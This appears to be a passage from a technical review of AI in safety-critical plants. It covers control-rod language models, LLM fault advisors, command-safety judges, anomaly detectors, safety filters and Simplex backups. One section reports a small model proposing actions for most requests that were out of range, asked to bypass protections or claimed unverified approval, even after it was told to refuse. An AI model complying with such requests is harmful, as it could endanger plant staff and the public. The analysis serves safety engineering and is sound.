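A high success rate can hide several of these weaknesses. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to write commands for control rods. The model receives the reactor's current power and target power and writes six numbers, which give the final position, start time and speed for each of two groups of rods, called banks. A reactor simulator then carries out the command and calculates the final power. The researchers trained the model on different amounts of data and ran 2,000 tests for each amount.

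| Training scenarios | Within 1% of target | Within 5% of target | Runs that missed by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

More data helped. With no miss of more than 10% in 2,000 runs, the zero-failure bound puts the probability of such a miss below about 0.15%, as long as the tasks stay the same.

The tasks were narrow, however, each consisting of a single command with no chance to correct it. The paper calls its tests "closed-loop" because the simulator executes the command, but the model received no measurements during the run. Every run began with the rods in the same positions, which were not among the model's inputs, so the model could not have accounted for a bank that started elsewhere. The score covered only the final power, so a command could count as a success even if it pushed the axial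 offset past its limit.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They state that the work does not address sensor faults or off-nominal operation (abnormal plant conditions), and that the model does not estimate its own uncertainty. They conclude, correctly, that the results do not establish safety for use in a high-consequence setting.

The paper puts more weight on the model's preference for one strategy, which it treats as evidence that the model had identified the most reliable one. In the training data, 30% of the commands moved only bank 1, 30% moved only bank 2, and 40% moved both. In the tests, the model trained on 100,000 scenarios moved only bank 2 in 76% of runs, and only one bank in 96%. Bank 1 always started fully withdrawn, while bank 2 started partly inserted, where a small movement has a large effect on power.

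This is not convincing, because the model trained on only 1,000 scenarios already had the preference before it became reliable. It moved bank 2 alone just as often, in 78% of runs, and those runs produced 576 of its 771 worst misses. The preference may instead come from the format of the commands. The first number in each command is bank 1's final position, which should be the same in every training example that moves only bank 2 but varies in the others. If the model tends to choose the most likely value for the first number, it will usually leave bank 1 where it is.

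Whatever the cause, the preference matters if bank 2 sticks or has no travel left. The largest model moved both banks together in only 75 runs and came within 5% of the target in 23 of them. The other 52 runs account for nearly all its misses of more than 5%.

The researchers also trained a version on two sets of starting positions and gave it those positions as input. When they swapped the banks' starting positions, its use of bank 2 alone fell from 80% to 47% of runs, so the preference depends partly on where the rods are. Its rate of success within 5% fell from 99.6% to 90.3%, and its largest miss grew from 10.5% to 21.2%. The model had trained on both arrangements, so this experiment does not show how it would handle an arrangement it had not trained on.

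### One model at many plants

Lee and colleagues hope operators can adapt one trained model to each new reactor in hours, instead of spending months tuning a separate controller. They retrained their model for a second, simpler simulator, where it came within 1% of the target in more than 94% of runs. The savings could be large, but the model's mistakes could carry over to every plant that adapts it.

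A second copy of the same model, given the same readings, adds no protection because both copies fail on the same demands. If two different safeguards each fail on 1% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in 10,000. Two copies of a model that fails on 1% of demands fail together on one in 100. Copies at different sites can also fail together. A heatwave that warms the river water at 20 plants could take 20 copies of a controller outside their training data in the same week, and a faulty vendor update could affect them all overnight. At nuclear stations, a string of shutdowns could also leave the grid short of power.

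A shared model can also do worse at one plant than at another because their equipment and mix of demands differ. According to the National Academies, medical models trained on images from particular MRI scanners similarly lose accuracy on images from other scanners.

A shared fault shows up as the same odd behaviour at two sites, which nobody will notice unless the owners compare records. If they do, one near miss can lead to a correction at every plant, which is an advantage over separate controllers.

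### Conventional controllers and people

Conventional controllers also fail in conditions they weren't designed for. At Louisville, a conventional control loop kept heating the vessel while the vent was shut. Most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). They suit plants that run near a steady state, where a linear approximation of the process is good enough. They can keep the temperature below a maximum only indirectly, through careful tuning.

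Controllers that rely on a mathematical model of the plant can also miss their targets. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) compares controllers for a fusion device. In simulation, a conventional controller that calculates its actions from such a model settled away from its target. Adding a term that builds up while an error persists corrected this, and a similar addition improved the learned controller. On the real device, the learned controller was about as accurate as the existing PID controller and used less control effort.

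Learned controllers can also handle some disturbances better than conventional ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), a learned controller took 3.5 seconds to return to within 2% of its target after a sudden disturbance, while a conventional controller took 6 seconds. Another learned controller was more sensitive to sensor noise.

Engineers can work out beforehand how a PID controller will behave at extreme temperatures, because its behaviour follows from three main settings. If the sensor is working, the controller opens the cooling valve further as the reactor gets hotter, until the valve is fully open. The cooling may still be too little or too late, but engineers can calculate when that will happen. An ordinary neural network isn't guaranteed to apply more cooling at 130 °C than at 100 °C unless its designers build that in.

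A predictive controller like the one in the French reactor study has a different advantage, because it checks each plan against the limits. Its perfect record in that study somewhat overstates how well it would perform on a real reactor, where its predictions would be wrong to some degree, because it planned with the same equations that the simulator used. But the software can report when it can't find a plan within the limits, whereas a network produces its next output regardless.

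People fail in unfamiliar conditions too, as the operators at Louisville did when they kept troubleshooting instead of leaving. The best evidence that people cope better than learned controllers comes from the drone races, where human champions easily beat the controllers once the track had changed. That result may not apply to plant operators, and none of these experiments compared operators with a learned controller during an unfamiliar fault.

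Operators have sources of information that a controller lacks. They can hear a rattling valve, look at a drawing or ring a colleague who saw something similar years ago. They can also shut the plant down because they don't understand what it is doing. A learned controller normally produces a valve position for any set of readings, however strange, so the plant will be shut down for that reason only if a person or separate equipment recognises that the readings are strange.

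## How language models fail when asked about plant actions

A language model's mistakes reach equipment only if a person or other software acts on its output. Companies and researchers are trying language models in three jobs, and errors reach the equipment differently in each.

| Job | How an error reaches equipment | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from plant records | An engineer copies a wrong figure or step into a work order, and a technician carries it out | Opening the cited document, a second engineer's review, a test after the work |
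| Advising on a developing fault | An operator follows bad advice, or software applies it | The operator's judgement, a simulation of the proposed action, the protection system |
| Turning a request into a command | The control system carries out the command | A conventional check against the plant's current state, interlocks, the protection system |

Staff may have days to check a work order and minutes to check advice during a fault, but they have no time to check a command that software carries out immediately.

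### Answering questions from plant records

Suppose an engineer asks for the opening pressure of a relief valve, and the assistant gives the figure for a similar valve on another vessel. The engineer puts it in a work order, and a technician sets the valve too high. A test after the work will catch the error only if the tester gets the correct pressure from another source. If the tester copies the figure from the same work order, the valve will pass and the error will stay hidden until the valve is needed. If the assistant cites its sources, staff can easily check the figure, but they have to open the cited document to do so.

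EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025) tested models on questions that 94 specialists wrote and reviewed, covering 35 areas of the power industry, many of them outside nuclear power. Leading models got 83% to 86% of the multiple-choice questions right. Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when the models had to write their own answers, and the top models scored only 46% to 71% on expert-level questions. Those models are now old, but *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, which EPRI updates as it tests new ones, still reports weaker results on expert-level and open-ended questions. The lower figures are the relevant ones for plants because staff don't ask multiple-choice questions.

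Searching the web added only 2% to 4%. Searching a plant's own documents should help more, because the answer is usually in them. In the first tests of an assistant that searches documents, EPRI (2026) counted 80% of answers as correct or partially correct. The partially correct answers could include dangerous ones, such as a list that omits one of the valves to close before maintenance.

The US nuclear regulator used to give trainee reactor operators a multiple-choice exam on reactor theory, components and thermodynamics, with a pass mark of 80%. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on 14 of these exams. A plant could run a model of this size on one workstation, without sending its documents to an outside company.

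| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| With passages from reference handbooks (best result) | 64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| Trained on 3,577 exam questions with worked explanations | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| Trained, with handbook passages (best result) | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |

A model that gets 80% of questions right would be expected to pass about eight of the exam papers, since its score on any one paper is about as likely to be above the pass mark as below it. Larger commercial models may well do better. But the papers leave out plant-specific operating limits and emergency procedures, which staff are likely to look up. Human candidates also had to pass a site-specific written exam and an operating test.

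None of these results gives an error rate for a product like NIVA on a plant's own records. *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (Nuclear News, 2025) noted the lack of standard nuclear benchmarks and announced a project to create a benchmark for document-search systems.

A good assistant could also prevent accidents. The company at Louisville had test results from 2012 that pointed to the danger, and an engineer copying the relief design in 2021 might have found them with a better search tool.

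### Advising on a developing fault

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports the most encouraging test of recent models. Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, connected language models to the Tennessee Eastman simulation and let them act without an operator. A model could change the targets of ordinary control loops within limits, switch on protective features that engineers had already built, run a prepared procedure, do nothing, or order a shutdown, but it could not move a valve directly. It could also try an action in a simulator first.

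Each model setup faced 13 scenarios three times, with different measurement noise, for 39 runs. With only its basic controls, the plant tripped in 15 of them. Claude Sonnet-5 avoided every trip when set to reason at length, and so did DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much cheaper model. Sonnet-5 had one trip at a lower reasoning setting and GLM-5.2 had two, for a total of three trips in 156 runs across the four setups.

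These results are evidence against the view that language models are too erratic for any role in control. However, a short table of fixed rules that responded to alarms also avoided every trip. The solution in the five dangerous scenarios was to switch on protective features that the basic controls left off, and simple rules could do that. Sonnet-5's main advantage was in diagnosis, since it named the true cause at some point in all 15 dangerous runs, compared with 2 for the rule table. Alhazmi acknowledges that engineers had already prepared a feature or procedure for every situation in the test. Reasoning would be most valuable in situations they had not prepared for.

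The number of runs is also small. By the zero-failure bound, 39 runs without a trip are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 7%. If the three runs of each scenario tend to turn out alike, the evidence is closer to that from 13 independent runs, and the bound rises to 21%.

The models were also too ready to act, intervening in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention. The intervention did no serious harm in 41 of these runs. In the other, GLM-5.2 misdiagnosed a self-correcting disturbance as several simultaneous faults, and its changes drained a vessel until the plant tripped. GLM-5.2 caused a second trip after it diagnosed the fault correctly and then changed its diagnosis. At the lower reasoning setting, Sonnet-5 mistook a change in feed composition for a sticking valve.

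Conventional software checked every proposed action, but it accepted all the actions that led to these three trips. It tested one action at a time, using a simulator that did not include the actual disturbance. When Alhazmi removed the checks from the best version of Sonnet-5, all 39 outcomes stayed the same. This suggests that the model's decisions were good without the checks, but it means the experiment provides little evidence that the checks could stop a bad decision.

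### Judging the action as well as the diagnosis

A correct diagnosis can lead to a bad action. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, therefore propose to score the two separately. A model must submit its recommendation as a structured record, which then goes through five checks:

- whether the record is complete and valid;
- whether the evidence it cites is in trusted plant data and still current;
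- whether it addresses the relevant hazard;
- whether procedures and the model's level of authority permit the action;
- whether a simulation or fixed rules predict acceptable consequences.

An action that fails any check is rejected, however well it does on the others. Holding, verifying a reading or passing the decision to someone else can all be correct answers, and in one test case the model must pass the decision on because it lacks the authority to act. The first release covers a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column, and includes no model scores.

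In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a reactor and distillation column with 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. They wrote 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, and the plant stopped in 18 of them without intervention. They then had four small language models try to keep the plant running, with five ways of checking the models' proposals. The table gives the number of scenarios in which the plant still stopped.

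| Check on each proposed action | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by a second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| ADMITBench's first four checks | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| All five ADMITBench checks | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

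In the first column, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as the fault lasted. In the other columns, the models normally acted only when something new happened, such as a serious alarm or a pump failure.

The models helped in most scenarios, often by starting a spare pump. But in one case, a drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking, and GPT-5 nano lowered the target for the liquid level, so the control system drew liquid out faster. The plant tripped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when no one intervened. The command was valid and within its permitted range, so a format check could not have caught the mistake.

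Asking the same model to review its own proposal is the least convincing safeguard. It made things worse in two of the five columns, and Vyas and Mercangöz note that both calls to the model may share the same errors. The rule-based checks helped the weakest model most, which may be partly because filling in the record prompted it to act. In four pump failures, it started the spare pump promptly when it filled in the record but did nothing otherwise. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be chance.

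Two features of the experiment make all the models look better than they would in a real plant. The simulation used for checking was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and no real plant has a simulation that matches it exactly. The simulated plant's clock also stopped while the software worked, which took between 8 seconds and nearly 7 minutes per decision on average. When the pump returning liquid to the column failed, the plant tripped about 7 minutes later, so the slowest combination could have been too late if the clock had kept running.

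### Turning a request into a command

Some interfaces let an operator type a request, which a language model turns into a machine command. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, cite a design for a spray-coating machine that has no safety check between the model and the controller, although its developers note that one could be added. Taukoor and colleagues show why using another model to judge whether each request is safe can't work if that model sees only the request.

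Take the command "open inlet valve for filling". It is safe if the tank is 50% full but not if the tank is 96% full. Let c be the command, s the state of the equipment, and σ(c, s) the correct answer. Then there are two states, s₁ and s₂, for which

σ(c, s₁) = allow, and σ(c, s₂) = deny.

A judge that computes its answer only from the text gives the same answer in both cases, because the text is identical. The correct answers differ, so one of the judge's answers must be wrong.

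Answering at random does not help on average. If the judge allows the command with probability q, it is right about the half-full tank with probability q and about the nearly full one with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct answers is

q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2.

If the judge's two answers are independent, the chance that it gets both right by luck is q(1 − q), which is at most a quarter.

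The proof makes no assumptions about the model's size or training, so it applies equally to future models and to an experienced engineer who sees only the typed request.

To test this, Taukoor and colleagues built 15 such pairs from a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. In 12 of the pairs, the two states differed in a single value. Four open models had to answer "allow" or "deny", first from the text alone, then with the equipment's rules, and finally with the rules and the current state. The researchers asked each question five times and took the most common answer. A pair counted as solved only if both answers were right.

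| Model | Accuracy on single cases, text only | Pairs solved, text only | Pairs solved, with rules | Pairs solved, with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 66% | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the models reliably told the cases apart without being given the plant's state. The three successes without it came from random variation, since the models gave different answers to identical prompts.

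The accuracy figures are misleading because 33 of the 50 single cases were unsafe. Mistral Small denied every command, so it was right 33 times, or 66%. Mistral 7B allowed every command and was right the other 17 times, or 34%. Neither model distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones. With 33 safe cases and 17 unsafe ones, their scores would have been reversed. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe cases, gives both models 50%.

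Supplying the state made correct answers possible, but Llama still denied 94% of the cases. The researchers then swapped the two states within each pair, which reversed the correct answers. Mistral Small answered 14 pairs correctly after the swap, Qwen answered 11, Mistral 7B answered 4 and Llama answered 1. The models that did well were therefore responding to the values themselves.

The proof does not depend on how the tests were set up, but the scores do, and they are weak evidence of how reliable language models are in general. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules, and only the filling station's rules came from a real controller. The models were small, and nobody executed a command on real or simulated equipment. The state information was also complete, correct and up to date, which is not always the case in a plant.

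A judge can recognize some hazards from the request and the rules alone, such as a speed above the permitted maximum. Giving Mistral 7B the rules raised its denials of out-of-range requests from 8 to 32 out of 35. General-purpose content filters did worse on hazards that depend on the plant's state. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands in the interlock tests. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands.

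The same study also used Mistral 7B to translate requests into commands. The model proposed an action for 123 of 132 requests that were out of range, asked to bypass a protection or claimed unverified approval. When instructed to refuse unsafe requests, it still proposed an action for 83.

### Missing information and poor reasoning

A language model can fail because it reasons poorly or because its input lacks a fact it needs, such as a tank level. A better model can fix only the first problem. Engineers can check for the second by looking for two plant conditions that call for different actions but give the model identical input. If they find such a pair, they need to change the input.

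The same argument applies to a level sensor stuck at 50%, which gives the model the same reading whether the tank is half full or about to overflow. A second level sensor, or a calculation from the flows in and out, would make the two inputs different. Readings can also go out of date. If a model takes several minutes to approve a command, the tank may have filled in the meantime, so the final check has to use readings taken when the command is executed.

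When models have the information they need, more capable ones should make fewer mistakes, and some evidence suggests they do. Given the same information, Mistral Small solved 13 pairs and Llama solved none. In Alhazmi's hardest scenario, with the same fault and noise, Sonnet-5 tripped the plant at the lower reasoning setting and kept it running at the higher one, though this compares only one run at each setting.

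Extra information does not always correct bad reasoning. Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini more details about the process in six scenarios that had gone badly. In several trials, both models kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining, although they had been given the relevant levels.

Poorly presented information can look like either problem. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the plant had to change the composition of its product. Sonnet-5 received a summary containing the target and measured values but did nothing in any of the three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from its target. When the summary also stated the difference between the two values, the model brought the composition to within 0.2 points of the target each time. A better model might have done the subtraction unprompted, but adding one line to the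 summary was a much easier fix.

A model that lacks information should ask for it. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), the older model GPT-4o advised on starting up a test rig and asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous, but the test covered only one scenario. Taukoor and colleagues did not give their models the option to ask. When Qwen was given the rules but not the plant's state, it gave no clear verdict in 37 of 50 cases. Some of the saved replies noted that values were missing, but some of these then assumed values.

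Many commands can be checked without waiting for language models to reason better. A conventional program that applied the interlock rules to the state solved all 15 pairs, as it had to, because the same rules defined the right answers. But anyone who has written down the rule and can read the state can likewise use a program to make the decision. The language model then only has to translate the request.

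### What interpretability research shows so far

Interpretability research examines a model's internal calculations to learn how it produces its answers. If engineers could follow those calculations, they might be able to check a language model more like they check conventional code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) tried this with a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma. Lee trained the model on questions about boiling-water reactors, then looked for the neurons (its small computing units) whose activity had changed most.

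Lee picked six neurons in one late layer and set their outputs to zero. Lee measured performance with BLEU, a score of how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. Training had raised the average score from 0.027 to 0.150, and zeroing the six neurons lowered it to 0.139. The drop was statistically significant, so these neurons contribute to the answers. But it undid only about 9% of the improvement, so most of what the model had learned must lie elsewhere. Zeroing six randomly picked neurons would show whether the effect is specific to the ones Lee chose.

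BLEU is also a poor measure of safety. "Keep the isolation valve closed during the test" and "keep the isolation valve open during the test" share all but one word, and Lee acknowledges that the score does not capture factual accuracy. Training cut the average answer from 71 words to 23, so some of the improvement may reflect a change in style.

Lee presents the method as a step towards the assurance that nuclear regulators require. It may become one, but finding neurons that affect an answer doesn't show that the answer is right, or in which conditions it will be wrong. Showing that a model's answer to "open inlet valve" depends on the tank level would be more useful for a plant. Taukoor and colleagues tested this by exchanging the two states, which doesn't require looking inside the model but covers only the cases that someone thinks to try.

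## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and limiting what AI can do

Nobody can test an AI system in every condition that might occur in a plant, so engineers add defences that don't depend on a complete list of those conditions. A monitor can detect when conditions are unlike the training data, and the plant can then stop relying on the AI. Other equipment can restrict the AI's output so that even a bad decision does no harm.

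### Recognising unfamiliar readings

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compare eight kinds of detector for learned controllers. One kind measures how far the current readings are from the average of the training data. Raw distance is misleading, because some readings vary more than others and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. If x is the current set of readings, μ is the average set, and Σ is a table of how the readings vary together (the covariance matrix), then

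D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose a reactor's feed rate and coolant flow normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.9, and each is now two standard deviations from its average. If both are high, the squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) is about 4. If the feed rate is high and the coolant flow is low, D² is 80. Separate alarms on the two readings would treat these cases alike, even though a high feed rate with low coolant flow could start a runaway reaction.

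This works if normal operation forms one roughly oval cloud of points. A plant that makes two products may have two clouds. The detector would rate a point halfway between them as normal, although the plant never runs there.

Another kind of detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings, say from 50 numbers to five, and then tries to rebuild the original 50. If developers train it only on normal operation, it usually rebuilds normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error is a warning. But some autoencoders also rebuild unfamiliar readings well, and so give no warning. A similar method forecasts the next readings and compares them with the actual readings.

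Developers can also train several models on the same task and measure how much their predictions disagree. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) used five networks to predict how quickly the plasma in a fusion device would become unstable. Disagreement rose with distance from the training data (rank correlation 0.73). The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the most. For cases that look unfamiliar, the paper recommends more cautious control, independent monitoring or a slower, fuller calculation.

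Disagreement among the models is stronger evidence that a prediction is unreliable than agreement is that it is reliable. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, point out that this method never compares the new input with the training data. If the models have learned much the same thing, they can agree and all be wrong. Five models that had each learned the quadratic reaction-rate curve from the earlier example would agree perfectly at 110 °C but predict about half the true rate. Tangsali and colleagues also warn that measuring an input's distance from the training data can fail when engineers do it inside a network, because the network may map an unfamiliar input to the same place as a familiar one.

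Mittag and colleagues tested their detectors on a simulated lunar lander. Several accurately detected disturbed observations and sudden changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in how the lander responded to commands were much harder to detect. A chemical plant is very different from a lander, but a sticking valve also changes how equipment responds to commands, and each reading may still look normal.

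### Missed events and false alarms

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more real events but raises more false alarms. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, converts false-alarm rates into a control room's daily workload. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29.

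Even three false alarms a day is about 1,050 a year. If the plant has ten real upsets in that year and the detector catches all of them, only about one alarm in 100 is genuine.

False alarms can also be more common just after a fault. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) tested four detectors on electricity grid faults. After a fault was over, they gave a false alarm on only 0.12% to 0.16% of decisions. But each episode involved several hundred overlapping decisions, and 11% to 19% of episodes had at least one such alarm. Before the fault, the figure was about 0.1% or less. The likely reason is that the grid was still settling. A chemical plant recovering from an upset could produce misleading readings in the same way, while its operators are already busy.

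The number of false alarms a plant can tolerate depends on what each one triggers. Three unnecessary shutdowns a day would be too many, but switching to a conventional controller three times a day might only waste a little steam.

### How well detectors work on real plants

Researchers have had little real data for developing machine-learning anomaly detectors for chemical processes. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes the simulated Tennessee Eastman process as the only large data set previously available for this purpose. *NoBOOM*, a newer collection, includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

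Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, ran 30 detectors on data from a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operators' mistakes, some of which the researchers caused on purpose. They scored each detector with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the share of anomalies that the detector finds):

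F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average score was 0.859 on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and 0.532 on the real plant. No detector scored above 0.718 on any of the three real data sets.

When the plant was distilling only water, the best score was 0.531, roughly what a detector with 50% precision and 50% recall would get. Such a detector would miss half of the anomalous time and, because anomalies made up 25% of the test data, raise false alarms during about a sixth of normal operation, or four hours a day.

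The simulation is easier because its faults start abruptly and persist. Hartung and colleagues cite a study in which even an untrained autoencoder scored above 0.93 on the simulation, so a high score there is weak evidence that a detector has learned anything useful. Real faults usually develop gradually, and the real sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones. The plant's controllers also hid faults by correcting for them, as with the fouled cooling coil described earlier. Hartung and colleagues therefore want detectors to monitor the controllers' actions as well as the process.

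A detector for gradual faults should add up small deviations. A cumulative-sum detector might subtract an allowance of 0.25 standard deviations from each reading's deviation, keep a running total that can't go below zero, and raise an alarm when the total reaches 5 standard deviations. A steady shift of half a standard deviation, too small to notice in a single reading, would trigger the alarm after about 20 readings. A short spike may not trigger it.

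Waiting for more evidence makes an alarm more reliable but also later. The faults in the Munich plant developed over 10 to 60 minutes. At Louisville, only 18 minutes passed between the vent valve closing and the vessel bursting, so a detector that needed half an hour of readings could not have warned operators in time.

Blakely tested 11 detectors against deliberate disturbances at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On a real sodium test loop, the best conventional statistical detector flagged nearly all disturbed readings for seven of the nine types of disturbance and almost none for the other two. The better of two neural detectors never flagged more than 12% on the loop. But on the simulated chemical process, the neural detectors flagged about 90% or more for two of seven types. These are percentages of readings, so a detector with a low rate might still detect the event. Dahm, Theos and colleagues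 (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, report more than 93% detection with under 1% false positives on data from the PUR-1 research reactor. If that detector made a decision every 30 seconds, a false-positive rate of 1% would still mean about 29 false alarms a day.

It is unclear whether neural detectors are better than conventional ones. They did worse in Blakely's test, but in the Munich study the best neural detectors had an average F1 of 0.624, compared with 0.562 for the best conventional ones. Both plants were in nearly steady operation, and Blakely expects neural detectors to do relatively better during startups and other transitions. Both studies found that good results on a simulator did not carry over to a real plant. A company that relies on a detector needs to measure its performance at the company's own plant, and needs another way to stop the AI when the detector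 fails to raise an alarm.

### Limiting the output

Suppose an AI controls the flow into a tank while pumps remove 2 m³ a minute. The simplest protection is a fixed cap on the inflow. To be safe even when the tank is full, the cap would have to be 2 m³ a minute, and then the AI could never raise the level. TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued, warns that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that it merely imitates the limiter.

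A safety filter allows more freedom by adjusting the limit to the state of the plant. Let h be the level, A the area, and q_in and q_out the flows in and out. The level rises at a rate of

(q_in − q_out) / A.

To keep the tank from overflowing, the filter lets the level rise no faster than a constant k times the remaining height:

(q_in − q_out) / A ≤ k × (5 − h), so q_in ≤ q_out + A × k × (5 − h).

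With k at 0.1 per minute and the level at 4.8 m, the limit is

2 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.2 m³ a minute.

The filter passes a request of 1.5 unchanged but reduces a request of 6 to 2.2. Even if the AI always requests as much as possible, the remaining height shrinks by about a tenth each minute and never reaches zero. After ten minutes, the level is about 4.93 m. Control engineers call this kind of rule a barrier function. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it would hold even if the requests were random.

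It does depend on the gauge. Suppose the gauge reads 0.5 m low, so that it shows 4.3 m when the true level is 4.8 m. The filter now permits

2 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 2.7 m³ a minute.

If the AI uses all of that, the tank passes 5 m after about 3.4 minutes, while the gauge still shows 4.5 m and the filter still permits 2.5 m³ a minute. The filter is working as its designers proved it would, but it is using an incorrect level reading.

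If engineers know that the gauge can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, they can set the filter's maximum to 4.5 m and give up a tenth of the tank. This margin doesn't help if the gauge sticks, because the error then grows as the tank fills. If the gauge sticks at 4 m, the original filter permits 3 m³ a minute indefinitely, and the tank is full ten minutes later. The tank can also overflow if the outflow reading is wrong or a valve doesn't close when the filter signals it to.

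### Switching to a simpler controller

Another approach is to take control away from the AI. In the Simplex architecture, an AI controller normally runs the process, and a monitor switches between it and a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. The backup can be less efficient than the AI as long as it keeps the plant safe. TR 5469 describes the same pattern and adds that the backup can be as basic as turning off the power.

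The monitor must switch to the simple backup controller while that controller can still recover the situation. Suppose the tank's inlet can deliver up to 6 m³ a minute and the outlet pumps may stop without warning. The monitor checks the level every 10 seconds, and the inlet valve takes a minute to close at a steady rate. In the worst case, the level rises 0.1 m before the next check and another 0.3 m while the valve closes, so the monitor has to switch at 4.6 m or below. If it waited until 4.9 m, the tank would overflow even if the backup controller worked correctly.

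The monitor can also switch when a detector flags unfamiliar conditions. This is better than relying on an imperfect detector alone, because if the detector misses something, the monitor still switches when the level reaches 4.6 m.

Simplex needs a simple controller that works, and companies often want AI where they don't have one. At Yokkaichi, conventional control had failed on the two valves that the AI now operates. But a backup there would only have to bring the column to a safe state, which might be much easier than also saving steam and making good butadiene.

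### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove a claim about every input in a range instead of testing some of them. Take a very small network that opens a cooling valve according to the temperature T in °C. It has two units:

a = max(0, T − 100) and b = max(0, T − 120),

and the valve opening, in percent, is 2a − 1.5b. An engineer wants to prove that the valve is at least 10% open at every temperature from 110 to 130 °C.

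A quick method works out the range of each unit separately. Over these temperatures, a lies between 10 and 30 and b lies between 0 and 10. The lowest opening these ranges allow is 5%, at a = 10 and b = 10, so the proof fails. But those two values can't occur together, because a is 10 only at 110 °C and b is 10 only at 130 °C. Splitting the temperature range at 120 °C solves the problem. From 110 to 120 °C, b is zero and the opening is at least 20%. From 120 to 130 °C, it is at least 2 × 20 − 1.5 × 10 = 25%. The claim is therefore true for every temperature in the range, including untested ones.

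Each unit in the neural network can be on or off, so two units can have up to four combinations, and 50 units can have more than a million billion. Verification software can rule out many of these quickly, but large networks are still much harder to verify than small ones. Engineers also have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network, because retraining changes it.

Unlike testing, a proof like this could guarantee that a learned controller never applies less cooling as the temperature rises. It would not show that 20% cooling is enough, because that depends on the reactor, and it would not help if the thermometer were stuck.

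It is often easier to leave the complicated software unverified and prove a property of a simple safeguard instead. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) did this in *Safe-ROS* for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. They added a separate program that must stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 cm, and proved that it does so using software that explores every possible run of the program. They also tested the robot with this safeguard in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory.

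The proof by Benjumea and colleagues covers the program's decision to stop, but not the sensor processing, the communication between programs or the safety of the robot as a whole. A robot moving at half a metre a second travels 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so a correct decision could still come too late. The stop program and the navigation software also use the same laser scans, so neither would react to an obstacle that the scanner missed.

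### Two safeguards that failed together at Buncefield

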